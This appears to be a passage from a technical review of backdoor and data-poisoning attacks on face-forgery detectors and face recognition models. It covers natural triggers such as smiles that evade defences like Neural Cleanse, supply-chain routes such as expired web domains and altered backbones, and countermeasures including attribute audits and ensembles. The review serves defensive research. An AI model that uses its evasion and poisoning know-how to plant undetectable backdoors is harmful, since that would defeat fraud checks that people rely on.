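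The results in the last column are suspiciously favourable to the attack. Chen and colleagues say that clean and triggered images overlap completely in STRIP and a related test, and the ASR changes by less than 0.01 percentage points after either one. But if a filter can't tell the two kinds of image apart and wrongly rejects 1% of clean images, it should also reject about 1% of triggered ones. Perhaps the triggered images were so unstable that the filters accepted all of them. If so, a filter that also rejected unusually unstable images might catch some of them.

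Other triggers had an ASR on the race task of 98.7% (red lips), 96.1% (glasses) and 81.9% (beard). Other ways of training the encoder gave 80.0% and 87.7%. Defences that don't depend on stability had mixed results. One that searches for a small trigger, much as Neural Cleanse does, narrowly missed the attack, with a score of 0.11 against a detection threshold of 0.10. Another flagged all but one of 4,558 triggered images, but also 96% of the clean ones. Using clean data to copy the encoder into a new one cut the ASR to about 3% on the emotion task but only to about 45% on the race task, and lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points.

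Strong blur and JPEG compression also reduced the ASR substantially, whereas compression had no effect in the smile experiments. The difference may be due to image size, since eyebrows cover few pixels in an image only 64 pixels wide, and to how strongly each team compressed its images. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test real make-up or glasses in front of a camera, or measure accidental activation. None of their tasks was forgery detection.

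### Natural or merely variable

Abbasi and colleagues conclude in their survey that many older defences work against reusable patches but struggle when the trigger depends on the picture. They add that filtering inputs or removing patches often fails when the trigger is an everyday feature, because such features fit the natural patterns in the data. The experiments support the first conclusion better than the second.

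These defences depend on a trigger making the network respond in the same way every time, whether or not it looks natural. A smile avoids this because it looks different on every face and uses features that clean faces also have. The pasted sunglasses in Fine-Pruning look natural only to a human viewer, and they didn't resist the defences, nor did the eyebrows in the first version of FIDA. Some triggers that aren't natural do resist them. The slight warp did well against the patch search and human judges, and Yuan and colleagues' hidden patterns, which differ from face to face, survived four attempts at removal.

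The results of Han and colleagues justify the claim that defences designed for small, fixed patterns work poorly on an attribute that a generator draws afresh for each face. The evidence is good for rotation, cropping and blending. The results don't justify the claim that such triggers are hard to detect in general, because every method tested treated the picture as a grid of pixels or a list of features, and none used information specific to faces, such as expression, age or skin.

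## Finding natural triggers and telling them from ordinary bias

A forgery detector that labels smiling fakes as real may have a planted backdoor, or it may have learned from clean data in which the real faces smiled more often than the fake ones. It behaves the same way in both cases, and clean models have many such weaknesses, so a scanner that finds one has not yet shown that someone attacked the model.

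### How much clean models give away

In 2022, Tao and colleagues searched 56 normally trained models, 40 of which classified images. For each model, they looked for a fixed way of altering inputs that would make the model assign most of them to one class. They searched for a single patch in one place, as Neural Cleanse does, but also for patches whose position and content depended on the image, and for changes of style. They made the style changes by converting the image into a list of features, altering those features and converting them back into an image. An alteration counted as a natural backdoor only if it was no larger than the planted trigger it resembled.

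They found 315 natural backdoors, including at least one in every model. Three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65, all of them patches. One patch covered 0.9% of the picture and made the model assign 93.8% of 50,000 test photographs to a single class. The table gives averages for 20 models trained on CIFAR-10, using the most vulnerable of the five or six target classes tried on each model.

| Alteration | Average ASR on clean models (%) |
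|---|---|
| Sunrise-like style | 89.8 |
| Patch | 88.3 |
| Window reflection | 79.7 |
| Colour filter | 68.0 |
| Slight warp | 31.5 |

The style results come closest to natural triggers, but a computer found these styles by searching for whatever fooled the model, so an ordinary photograph taken at sunrise might not have the same effect. None of the models dealt with faces.

The training data seem to be the main cause. Alterations found using three models also worked on models with different architectures trained on the same data, mostly with an attack success rate (ASR) above 70%. Developers who distrust a model and train a new one on the same images may therefore reproduce the weakness, just as they would if the images were poisoned.

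Scanners had the same problem in larger tests. In TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, competing teams built scanners for planted backdoors. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) looked at which clean models the scanners misjudged. In most of the rounds they examined, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were misjudged by at least half of the teams. In one round that used text models, half of these misjudged models had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 available. Models trained to resist adversarial examples were also misjudged more often in some rounds, but neither pattern held in every round.

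Reese and colleagues then tried to attack road-sign classifiers with small optimised patches. Planted triggers in these models worked almost every time. After the researchers excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, no small patch on a sign had an ASR above 80%. They concluded that planted triggers were effectively a different class of attack.

The 93.8% patch shows that a defender can't always tell an attack from a natural weakness by its strength. The gap between the two studies may be due to their different models and rules for placing patches, and to the road-sign models having some defences against adversarial examples. Planted natural triggers can also be fairly weak. The slight smile in Han and colleagues' experiments had an ASR of 86.3%, less than the average for a sunrise-like style on clean models. A very strong reaction is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't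 show whether the cause is an attack or a natural weakness.

### Trigger objects already in the photographs

An attacker can also use objects already in a dataset as triggers. In 2022, Wenger and colleagues looked for such triggers by turning two public image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, into networks. Each object was a point, and the line between two points was weighted by the number of pictures that showed both objects. An object with many heavy lines makes a useful trigger because it appears often and alongside many different objects.

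The method then picks objects that often appear with the trigger but rarely with each other, so that the model doesn't associate one of them with the attacker's label. In Open Images, it found that jeans could be a trigger for pictures of skateboards, high heels, guitars, scarves and motorcycles. The attacker relabels only the pictures that include jeans. Wenger and colleagues report that models trained this way behaved like those trained on photographs taken specifically for the attack.

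The same search should work on a face dataset with attribute labels, with smiles or glasses in place of jeans. An attack using such a trigger would leave wrong labels for a defender to find, but no traces of editing. An attacker might not even need wrong labels. Thousands of genuine portraits of broadly smiling people, all correctly labelled "real", create the same correlation whether an attacker supplies them deliberately or a careless collector takes them from a modelling agency's website. A defender could not distinguish the two cases from the pictures or labels alone.

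### Forgery detectors are biased anyway

Forgery detectors already react to attributes unrelated to forgery. *GBDF* (2022) reports that popular datasets of manipulated faces are skewed by gender and that common detectors mostly perform better on men. *A Large-scale Universal Evaluation Benchmark For Face Forgery Detection* (2024) compares detectors across nine attributes, including expression and glasses, and finds that age has a significant effect. *Age-Diverse Deepfake Dataset* (2025) notes that models trained on skewed data do worse on under-represented groups even when their overall accuracy is higher.

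The most careful test is by Lamsaf, Cascone and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection*. In ordinary photographs, attributes tend to occur together, so a detector that seems to react to grey hair may be reacting to wrinkles. The researchers avoided this by covering all 46,656 combinations of the attributes they studied. For each combination, they generated four faces with StyleGAN and four with Stable Diffusion, then ran five detectors on them.

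For an attribute $a$, let $\text{TPR}(a=1,c,t)$ be the share of fakes that the detector catches at threshold $t$ when the face has the attribute and its other attributes are $c$. The bias is the average difference that the attribute makes,

$$\Delta(a,t)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\bigl[\text{TPR}(a{=}1,c,t)-\text{TPR}(a{=}0,c,t)\bigr],$$

where $C$ is the set of combinations of the other attributes. Lamsaf and colleagues averaged this over all thresholds and tested whether the result differed from zero. Because they ran 250 tests (25 attributes, five detectors, two generators), they accepted a result only if its chance probability was below 0.00004. About 100 of the 250 passed.

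| Attribute | Significant results, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| No make-up | 8 |
| Bald | 8 |
| Heavy make-up | 6 |
| Old | 4 |
| Young | 3 |
| Child | 1 |

With so many images, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so these counts show how common bias is but not how large it is. The 25 attributes also left out expression, even though a smile is the best-studied natural trigger for forgery detectors.

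An attribute's overall frequency in the training data appears to be a poor guide to a detector's bias on it. Lamsaf and colleagues took the four detectors trained on FaceForensics++ and compared each one's bias on an attribute with the share of that dataset's faces that had it. The correlation ranged from −0.93 to 0.64 on Stable Diffusion faces and from −0.16 to 0.63 on StyleGAN faces. For Xception, it was −0.93 on Stable Diffusion faces and 0.03 on StyleGAN faces. The poor match makes some sense, because an attribute that is common in both real and fake training faces doesn't help a detector tell them apart.

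### Naming the worn object

Raj and colleagues tried to identify the object that triggers a backdoored face recognition network. They assumed that the defender has the network and some clean photographs but none of the poisoned ones. The first step looks for a picture $v$ that, when added to any face $x$, makes the network $f$ name the person $t$:

$$\min_v\ \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\ell(f(x+v),t)+\lambda_1\,\text{TV}(v)+\lambda_2\lVert v\rVert_1\bigr].$$

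The second term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and the third penalises large changes. Together they favour a few solid blobs over scattered noise.

A blob isn't a wearable object, so the second step compares it with pictures of 50 real accessories. For each accessory, the method finds the position and size at which it looks most like the blob, pastes it there on clean faces, and counts how many of those faces the network then identifies as $t$. It ranks the accessories by this count, with the most suspect first.

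Raj and colleagues tested this on 50 networks, each with a different hat, mask, bow tie, moustache or pair of sunglasses as its trigger. The method's top five candidates included an object of the right kind and colour in 74% of cases, compared with 56% for a brute-force search that pasted every accessory in many places. When they added 101 irrelevant objects to the collection, the rates fell to 68% and 38%. When a backdoor needed two objects at once, the method identified them in only 20% of cases, and brute force never did.

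It did much worse at deciding whether a network had a backdoor at all. At the threshold Raj and colleagues chose, it caught 94% of the backdoored networks but also flagged half of the clean ones. They say that flagging clean networks shows it can find unintended weaknesses, although they still count these flags as false alarms. The false alarm rate is very uncertain because they tested only ten clean networks. If that rate were accurate and one network in 100 had a planted backdoor, fewer than 2% of the alarms would point to an attack.

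A defender can't paste a smile onto a face as they could a hat, but they could replace the collection of accessories with a collection of editing directions. The second step would then add each direction to the latent codes of some generated faces and count how many of the edited faces the detector accepts. The first step would be less useful because a single blob, like the fixed patch in Neural Cleanse, is a poor match for a smile.

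### Two methods from 2026

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a defence that needs only the model's predictions. It divides a picture into regions, erases one region at a time and fills the gap with plausible content. If the model's prediction changes, the region is suspect. The defence then fills in all the suspect regions of the original picture together and runs the model again. It skips any region larger than a quarter of the picture, because such a region is probably the main subject.

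The tests included patches, blended patterns, triggers that vary with the picture and pairs of triggers. On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered the average attack success rate for the five main attacks from 97.9% to 3.8%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 91.9% to 85.8%. The most relevant test used a semantic trigger called VSSC on ordinary photographs, where the success rate fell from 91.6% to 5.1%. The defence did worst on triggers computed separately for each image, which still worked 16.3% of the time.

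None of the tests involved faces or facial attributes, and the method seems a bad fit for forgery detectors. For larger pictures, it fills the replaced region with Stable Diffusion output, so a genuine photograph given a new mouth becomes partly generated. A good detector should then change its output to "fake", which the defence would flag as a possible trigger. Youth and rough skin also affect the whole face, which in a cropped portrait probably exceeds the size limit.

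Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, inspect the training data instead. Their method needs a model trained on the suspect data and about 30 trusted images per class. For each training image it takes the model's features $h_i$ and imitates them as closely as possible with a weighted average of the features $h_j^{r}$ of trusted images with the same label. It keeps the remainder:

$$r_i=h_i-\sum_j\alpha_{ij}h_j^{r},\qquad \alpha_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\alpha_{ij}=1.$$

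This subtraction removes most of the ordinary variation within a class. If many of the remainders in a class point the same way, those images may share a trigger. The method measures the strength $U_c$ of this shared shift in each class $c$, flags classes where it is unusually strong, and removes the images that lie furthest along it.

Yang and colleagues tested SCR against twelve attacks on three datasets of small images of objects and animals. On average, SCR found more than 99.5% of the poisoned images in each dataset and wrongly removed less than 2% of the clean ones. One of the attacks, BAAT, uses semantic attributes as triggers and leaves the labels correct. SCR found every BAAT image in all three datasets, whereas one rival method that did well on most other attacks found none in one dataset. No test used facial attributes. SCR removed nothing from unpoisoned data. This is an encouraging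 sign that it doesn't mistake ordinary bias for a trigger, though these datasets may have less bias than face datasets do.

It seems likely to do well against the smile attack. Some of the trusted photographs would show smiling people, so the subtraction should remove much of the smile. The remainder would include the generator's traces, which all the poisoned faces share and genuine photographs lack.

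But the published version can't flag anything in a dataset with only two labels. It selects a class when

$$Z_c=\frac{U_c-\operatorname{median}(U)}{\operatorname{median}_k\lvert U_k-\operatorname{median}(U)\rvert}>10.$$

With two classes, both shifts are equally far from the median, as with the mask sizes in Neural Cleanse, so $Z_c$ can never exceed 1. Skipping this selection wrongly removed between 47% and 63% of the clean images in Yang and colleagues' tests. A defender could perhaps compare the shifts with those from forgery datasets known to be clean instead.

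### An audit of attributes and labels

A simpler approach uses the one thing that a natural trigger planted with false labels can't do without, which is a correlation between an attribute and a label. An auditor runs software that labels the attributes of every training face, then compares how often each attribute appears under "real" and under "fake". If it appears in a share $p$ of $n$ faces labelled "real" and in a share $p'$ of $n'$ faces labelled "fake", the usual test statistic is

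$$z=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac1n+\frac1{n'}\right)}},$$

where $p^*$ is the share in both groups together. If the true shares are equal, $z$ lies between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time.

Suppose that 4% of faces smile broadly and, independently, 5% look very young (the same invented percentages as for the smile attack). In a clean dataset with 24,000 faces under each label, 48 faces under each label would have both attributes. An attacker adds generated faces that have both, all labelled "real".

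| Poisoned faces added | Both attributes, labelled "fake" | Both attributes, labelled "real" | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 48 of 24,000 | 1,448 of 25,400 | 35.7 |
| 50 | 48 of 24,000 | 98 of 24,050 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 48 of 24,000 | 78 of 24,030 | 2.7 |

An auditor who checked only this pair would notice even the 30 faces, since chance produces a $z$ that far from zero less than 1% of the time. But the auditor doesn't know in advance which pair to check, and forty attributes make 780 pairs. About six of those would show a difference this large by chance. To keep the risk of even one false alarm near 5%, the auditor has to ignore any $z$ below about 4. At that threshold, the auditor would miss the 30 faces and just barely detect the 50.

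Thirty poisoned faces against 48 contrary examples would probably be too few for a reliable backdoor anyway, so the auditor's main problem is ordinary differences between real and generated faces, not chance. If 6% of the real people in a dataset smiled broadly and only 4% of the generated ones did, $z$ would be about 10 with no attacker involved. Real and fake faces often come from different collections, so many pairs could pass the threshold. Ranking those pairs by ratio helps. The smile in this example is 1.5 times as common under "real", whereas the pair with 1,400 poisoned faces is 28 times as common.

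The attribute labels also have to be accurate. In *CounterFace* (2024), which tests face recognition with generated faces, an automatic labeller was right about glasses in 77 of 80 pictures but about smiles in only 60 of 80, where guessing would have been right in 40. If the auditor's software wrongly labelled 2% of the other faces as having both attributes, the $z$ for the 30 poisoned faces would drop from 2.7 to 0.9. A measurement may work better than a yes-or-no label. Han and colleagues identified broad smiles by how much of the face the mouth took up, and a defender can do the same.

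The attacker can't easily evade this audit. Adding smiling young fakes labelled "fake" would even out the numbers, but it would also undo the correlation the backdoor depends on. It would be better for the attacker to use an attribute that nobody measures. Han and colleagues' optimised trigger, for example, looks like rough skin, which an auditor might well not think to check.

A high ratio gives the auditor a short list of faces to check, though it doesn't prove an attack either. If most of the 1,448 faces labelled "real" turn out to be generated, somebody has mislabelled them, and if they all came from one supplier, deliberate poisoning is a serious possibility. If the labels are correct, the dataset is skewed, but the auditor can't tell whether anybody skewed it on purpose.

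Two published tests come close to this audit. Lamsaf and colleagues compared attribute shares with bias in forgery detectors, but they were studying fairness, not looking for poison. Reese and colleagues used the same $z$ to find conditions under which a clean classifier of satellite images made more or fewer mistakes. For example, if a model has learned to associate football pitches with schools, an army could disguise a base by building a pitch there. In their data, the error rate for military sites differed sharply for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning, with a $z$ of −14.3. They tried hundreds of time windows to find that one, but a value this extreme is still easily significant after correcting for the number of windows. They left testing whether such scores explain the scanners' false alarms to later work.

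### Acting without knowing the cause

A forger can exploit a detector that misses smiling fakes whether the weakness was planted or accidental. The developer can therefore start by measuring the weakness and investigate its origin later.

The most direct test is to generate some fakes, edit one attribute at a time and see how many more of them the detector accepts as real. Lamsaf and colleagues' measure of bias does roughly this, and only expressions would need to be added to its list of attributes. The test would easily reveal a backdoor like the smile in Han and colleagues' main experiment, since that detector would accept about one of 100 fakes before the edit and 98 after it. Testing 25 attributes alone and in all 300 possible pairs, with 100 faces each, would take 32,500 edited faces, which a small team could easily manage.

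The generator and editing method can affect the result. If the detector learned the traces of one editing method along with the smile, smiles made another way might not trigger it. It is safest to use every generator that contributed fakes to the training data and to try several strengths of each edit. Even then, the test covers only the listed attributes.

When an attribute matters, the developer can retrain on data in which it is equally common under both labels. In the invented example, that means adding 1,400 smiling young fakes labelled "fake", so that being young and smiling no longer predicts the label. If anyone can identify the wrongly labelled faces, removing them is better still. Lamsaf and colleagues note that earlier attempts to rebalance datasets improved fairness only modestly, so the developer should repeat the edited-attribute test after retraining.

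Defenders can also retrain a model on the alterations a scanner finds, correctly labeled. Tao and colleagues did this with a clean CIFAR-10 model. Training on patches cut the ASR of patches from 95.0% to 26.9%, but a sunrise-like style still worked 73.3% of the time. Training on style changes cut the style's ASR to 35.8% but left that of patches at 82.1%. Accuracy fell by about one to two percentage points. Retraining mostly fixed the kind of weakness it targeted, so a forgery detector hardened against patches would probably still need smiling fakes in its training data.

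## How poisoned data or models could reach real face systems

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that research on poisoning usually assumes the attacker can already change the training data, without explaining how. Research on attacks against face models does the same. The table lists the assumptions behind four of these attacks.

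| What the attacker does | Example | What the attacker needs | Who would have to be dishonest or careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds labelled images | Smile attack, Han and colleagues | Control of the images and labels in a few per cent of the training set | A data supplier or labelling firm, or a developer who accepts outside labels unchecked |
| Alters images but not labels | *Poisoned Forgery Face* | Access to a tenth of the real videos | The dataset's publisher, or someone who passes on a copy |
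| Fine-tunes a shared encoder | FIDA, Chen and colleagues | A clean encoder and some face images, but no knowledge of what others will build with it | The encoder's provider, or a developer who downloads an unofficial version |
| Releases an altered generator | Planted bias, Naseh and colleagues | A public generator and less than $20 worth of poisoned images | The generator's publisher, or a company that offers it to users unchecked |

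All of these attackers rely on the developer accepting data or a model from outside, and none has to break into the developer's computers. The risk therefore depends largely on where developers get their data and models.

### Public benchmarks and scraped images

*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for deepfake detectors that is a good example of current practice. The organisers supplied only 1,000 training images but let teams add any public dataset. The fourth-placed team pooled 377,343 frames from 14 datasets, including FaceForensics++ and two versions of Celeb-DF.

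Pooling dilutes poison. If the 14 datasets were equal in size and half real, and an attacker had altered a tenth of the real faces in one of them, the altered faces would make up

$$\frac{1}{14}\times\frac12\times\frac1{10}\approx 0.36\%$$

of the pool. Most of the attacks on forgery detectors used between about 3% and 10%. On the other hand, a popular benchmark ends up in many developers' pools, so poisoning one would reach many detectors at once.

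An outsider would find it hard to tamper with the best-known benchmarks. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), a study of one deepfake detector, used copies of FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF obtained from their authors under signed agreements, while its WildDeepfake test images came from a public copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The agreements limit who receives the data, which leaves fewer people in a position to change the files, but they don't prove that the data are clean.

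Two teams' choices would also have interfered with the smile attack. The fourth-placed team removed entirely generated faces. This would remove the attacker's correctly labelled fakes but might miss the smiling ones, which are labelled as photographs. The detector might then accept all of the attacker's faces, smiling or not. The third-placed team relied heavily on real photographs and self-blended copies of them, and the label conflict should make a smile a poor trigger for its detector.

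Detectors that learn from scraped images are more exposed. *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (Pantsios, Karageorgiou et al., 2026) describes a method for collecting new training images from fact-checking articles. A language model reads each article and describes any AI-generated pictures the article mentions. A second model searches the pictures linked to the article for matches, which become "fake" examples. The method found 2,884 images. In a hand-checked sample of 300, 91.95% of the labels were correct, which suggests that about 230 of the full set were wrong.

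These errors mostly help someone who wants genuine photographs rejected. Forgers need a fake to be included among the "real" examples. Pantsios and colleagues draw their real examples from a separate pool of 213,674 images, picking the ones that look most like the collected fakes. A generated face in that pool might therefore be more likely than average to be picked, though they did not test this. Developers have a good reason to take the risk, because the full method, which also adds images from new generators, raised the average accuracy of two detectors by about 8% and 9%.

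Developers also get fakes from other people's generators. *Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection* (2025) used nine commercial online platforms to make a dataset of more than 60,000 forged images, one of the 14 datasets that the fourth-placed team pooled. *Community Forensics* (2024) used thousands of generators, including models from Hugging Face. A dishonest platform could hide a pattern in its pictures, but the dataset's creators would correctly label them "fake". The detector could then learn to treat the pattern as a sign of forgery, which might help discredit a genuine photograph but wouldn't get a fake accepted.

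### Shared backbones

Many current detectors start from a backbone, a large network that someone else has trained on general images. The winning team in the competition fine-tuned DINOv3, a backbone trained without labels. The second-placed team averaged the scores of five models, four of which used DINOv3. Other developers freeze the backbone, leaving it unchanged, and train only a small classifier on its features. *Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as typical of recent detectors based on vision transformers, the type of network behind most of these backbones.

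A backdoor in a frozen backbone would remain in every detector built on that backbone, but it would work only if it affected the features that the new classifier uses to recognise forgeries. The FIDA attack did this for classifiers of race, emotion and age, but nobody has shown the same for forgery detection. Fine-tuning changes the backbone and might weaken a backdoor, although attackers have designed some backdoors to survive retraining of the last few layers.

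The original publisher of a popular backbone would risk its reputation by planting a backdoor. A more plausible attacker would publish a modified version, perhaps one advertised as better at faces.

### The price of poisoning web data

Some datasets are lists of web addresses for images, each with a label or caption, and every user has to download the images separately. If a website's domain name expires, anyone who buys it can put a different image at the old address, while the label or caption in the dataset stays the same. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, for $60.

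They also examined three older datasets for face recognition. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Dataset | Images | On expired domains (%) | Buyable for $1,000 (%) | Approximate number buyable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 3.70 | at least 0.17 | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51 | at least 0.61 | 610 |
| PubFig | 60,000 | 6.48 | at least 0.32 | 190 |

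The attacker can't edit the labels, but can get the same effect as a false label by putting one person's picture at an address listed under another person's name. Making the model identify everyone with the trigger as one chosen person is harder, because the addresses the attacker can buy are probably spread over many names, with only a few listed under the target's.

These prices don't apply to FaceForensics++ or Celeb-DF, whose creators distribute the files themselves. They matter more for backbones and text-to-image generators trained on captioned web images. Carlini and colleagues simulated such an attack by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, without changing any captions. In 60% of cases, the trained model gave one chosen image the attacker's label. Getting one image mislabeled is easier than planting a backdoor, which has to work on any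 image with the trigger.

The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already done this. In a smaller dataset, they found one domain whose new owner had replaced the images, but only with advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M.

### NIST's classification and the documented cases

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards institute NIST (2025) groups poisoning attacks mainly by their aim. Availability attacks make a model worse in general, targeted attacks change its output for a few chosen inputs, and backdoor attacks change it for any input with the trigger. Clean-label backdoors usually need more poisoned examples, but NIST considers them more realistic because attackers often can't control labels. Model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model directly, is a separate category that includes models from dishonest suppliers, and FIDA belongs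 in that category.

NIST also warns that semantic triggers would be a problem for defences that reconstruct the trigger or inspect the model. The smile experiments with Neural Cleanse are consistent with this warning.

NIST describes poisoning as difficult to carry out in practice and lists three real examples. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, so that it would misclassify that type of ransomware. None of these involved a face generator or forgery detector, but that is only weak evidence that nobody has backdoored one, because a backdoored model gets normal test scores and its owner may never notice.

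All three systems kept learning from data that outsiders sent them. A forgery detector that regularly retrains on scraped pictures is more like them than a detector trained once on a fixed benchmark.

### Easier ways past a face check

Criminals already attack face checks without touching the training data. NIST reports that ID.me, an identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed pictures and videos of someone else. According to US prosecutors, one man later wore wigs to get fake driving licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

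Forgery detectors are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. Musso and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows only which backbone a detector uses. The attacker trains a small network on the same backbone to separate real images from fake ones, then changes each pixel of a fake by at most 8 levels out of 255 so that the image's features resemble those of real images. The attack succeeded on 100% of the fakes and photographs that detectors built on CLIP had previously classified correctly, and on 99% for Swin. The rate was 56% for DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. When the attacker's training data and image processing didn't match the detector's, success on CLIP fell to 70%. The test images were not limited to faces.

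Detectors that don't use a trained classifier can still be attacked. Some pass an image through the autoencoder of a known generator and measure how much it changes, since generated images usually change less than photographs. These detectors aren't trained on labelled faces, so there are no training labels to poison. But in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) added faint noise that made generated images harder to reconstruct. The same altered images misled all three detectors they tested, and the attack still worked after compression and blurring. This weakens Yuan and colleagues' argument that adversarial examples are fragile because simple processing removes them, and strong blur also disabled Yuan and colleagues' own trigger.

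Forgers may not need to compute an attack against a model. In *WildFakeToolBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turned advice from forums, photography blogs and similar sites into 156 simple image-processing tools. They applied these to 105 generated images and tested six detectors. When the attacker could try five settings per image, the best tool for each detector fooled it on 25% to 100% of the images it had previously caught. Most tools did little, and a tool that worked on one detector often failed on another. Combinations of eight selected tools could get more than 80% of the images past any of the detectors, but the attacker could try up to 1,275 versions of each image.

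### When a backdoor would be worth the effort

A forger who needs only one picture to be accepted, and can keep trying, has little reason to plant a backdoor. The best tool in Li and colleagues' test worked on about one picture in four against the most resistant detector, so a forger who knew which tool to use would need about four pictures on average.

A backdoor is more useful when the forger can't see the detector's decisions, gets only one chance, or needs many pictures to pass. If ten pictures all have to pass and the results are independent, the smile trigger's ASR of 97.7% gives a $0.977^{10}\approx 79\%$ chance of success. The 70% that Musso and colleagues achieved with adversarial examples, using mismatched training data, gives $0.7^{10}\approx 3\%$. This comparison overstates the backdoor's advantage, since the smile was tested in favourable conditions and adversarial examples did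 just as well when the attacker knew more.

The attacker can also reuse a trigger, even on images from another source. Yuan and colleagues poisoned detectors with data from FaceForensics++ to make them classify real faces with a hidden pattern as fake. When the researchers added the pattern to real faces from Celeb-DF, every detector misclassified at least 98% of them. However, clean detectors did little better than chance on that dataset, so some of these errors might have occurred anyway.

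However, the attacker has to act before training, often without knowing who will use the data or whether the backdoor worked. The developer may later retrain the detector on other data or replace it. An ordinary fraudster would do better with a simpler method, such as wearing a wig or editing a photo. Poisoning makes most sense for a data supplier who can poison many detectors at once and sell the trigger, or for a well-funded group preparing a forgery that has to get past the detector on the first try.

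### Which safeguards address which route

**Records of data origin** help against added images and altered copies. A developer who knows where each image came from can compare suppliers and remove all images from a bad one. NIST describes methods for tracing a detected attack to the training examples responsible, and good records would then identify the supplier.

A publisher that distributes a dataset as a list of web addresses can include a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file does. This stops the expired-domain attack only if users check the hashes. FaceScrub and PubFig include them, but Carlini and colleagues found that nearly all third-party download programs ignored them. Strict checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing. By August 2022, about 183 million images in LAION-400M (roughly 45%) had changed. A hash also can't reveal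 poison that was already in the picture when the publisher computed the hash.

**Trusted labels** would stop the smile attack, which needs generated faces labelled "real". Developers can get such labels by taking photographs and generating fakes themselves, or by having experts check samples from each supplier. Trusted labels don't help against *Poisoned Forgery Face*, whose labels are all correct.

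**Several independently trained detectors** help against poisoned data and poisoned backbones if they share neither training data nor a backbone. Many of the competition's combined detectors would not meet this condition. Both of the third-placed team's models used the DINOv3 backbone, as did four of the second-placed team's five. A reconstruction-based detector could also help detect generated faces, since poisoned training labels can't affect it.

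How developers combine the scores also matters. The second-placed team averaged raw scores, which have no upper or lower limit. If positive scores mean "fake", and four clean detectors give a fake a score of 2 while a backdoored one gives it −10, the average is

$$\frac{4\times 2-10}{5}=-0.4,$$

and the fake passes. A majority vote would reject it four to one. Developers could also send any picture on which the detectors strongly disagree to a person.

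**Verified model files** protect against altered copies of encoders and generators. A digital signature can show that a file came from its stated publisher and hasn't been changed since, but a dishonest publisher could still sign a backdoored model. A virus scan wouldn't help because the backdoor is in the model's weights, not in malicious code. A developer who doubts an encoder's publisher needs other tests, such as *BackdoorIDS* (2026), which looks for triggered images using only the image and the suspect encoder. NIST calls designing models that can withstand supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem.
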